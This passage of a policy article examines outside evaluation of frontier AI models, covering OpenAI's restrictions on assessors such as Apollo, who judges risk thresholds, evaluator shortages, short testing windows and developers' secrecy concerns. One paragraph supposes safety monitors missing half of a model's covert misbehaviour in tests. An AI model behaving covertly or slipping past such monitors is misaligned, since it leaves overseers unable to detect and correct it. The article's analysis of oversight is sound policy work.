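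But OpenAI still controls much of what the assessors can learn. It can withhold information from Apollo for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, and in many cases it approves each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). If an employee not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

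Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The company replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Staff may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI fired three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the company fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an employee who knows of a problem now has more reason to wait for permission before mentioning it.

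### Who judges the threshold

A developer can cite a reviewer's approval in support of a weaker threshold only if the reviewer examined whether that threshold was safe enough. Most of these arrangements do not require the reviewer to examine this.

| Arrangement | Does the developer have to take part? | What the reviewer examines | Does the reviewer judge the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Yes, if it signs the Code, with two exemptions | The model, for each systemic risk | No |
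| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if it is a large developer, from 2028 | Probably compliance with the developer's framework | Probably not |
| California SB 813 | No, in the 2025 version | Whether the company meets safety criteria | Possibly, if the criteria do not come from the developer |
| White House accord | No | Safety practices | The accord does not require it |
| Anthropic and Faculty | No | Safeguards and the model's behaviour | Not part of the announced work |
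| OpenAI's four assessors | No | Training, behaviour and monitoring | Not part of the announced work |

If Apollo found that OpenAI's monitors miss half of the covert misbehaviour in Apollo's tests, OpenAI could no longer rely on those monitors to justify a looser limit. But a finding that the monitors work well would not show whether OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is too high.

A private evaluator has no better claim than a developer to decide how much danger other people should bear, so reviewers who judge thresholds would need to apply a limit set by a public body. California could supply one if it adopts the baseline standards that its governor recommended in November. Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what the government should do when outside assessors find a model unacceptably risky. Fathom reports that Anthropic would let the government block or deter the model's release,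 while OpenAI's proposal gives the government only an advisory role.

### Few evaluators and little time

There may not be enough people to do this work. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If ten developers each released three models a year, and a team of three spent 20 business days testing each model for each of the EU Code's four main risks, the testing would take 7,200 working days a year, or about 33 people working full-time. That total is manageable, but a virologist can't fill in for a hacker, and several companies may release models in the same month. Audits of whole companies would take more people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team.

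Evaluators are also short of time. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

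Agreed methods would help, but Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that other assurance professions took decades to develop theirs. In the meantime, governments could license only highly qualified evaluators, but *Ecosystem Requirements*, by the US government agency NTIA, warns that strict credentials could shrink the supply of evaluators further. It suggests that openness about methods may be the most important check on quality. AEF-1 takes this approach by having evaluators disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest, so that readers can give less weight to a test that lasted only four days, for example.

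### What developers fear

Developers worry most about secrets, because evaluators who work inside one laboratory could carry its methods to a rival. Yet the information a company most wants to protect may be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. Reuters reports that the two sides have discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Staff will speak less freely in front of an observing colleague, and exclusive assignments would divide an already small workforce among the companies. A cooling-off period before an evaluator moves to a competitor would inhibit conversation less, but it would also make scarce evaluators unavailable for a time.

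Cost is a weaker objection from the largest companies. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Small developers have a better case, and the EU Code allows them to ask the AI Office for support.

Outside review need not cause serious delay if it begins early. OpenAI first warned about Astra's hacking abilities on 7 August, and the release began on 3 September, a span of 20 business days counting both dates. An outside team ready to start on 7 August could have had the full recommended time without delaying the release, provided the model changed little in between.

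The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessment can complement a company's internal work but not replace it, since the company knows its own systems best. It also says outside assessment is particularly valuable when a model approaches a dangerous threshold or when the developer lacks specialised or classified knowledge. Both are often true of a developer asking for a weaker biological weapons threshold.
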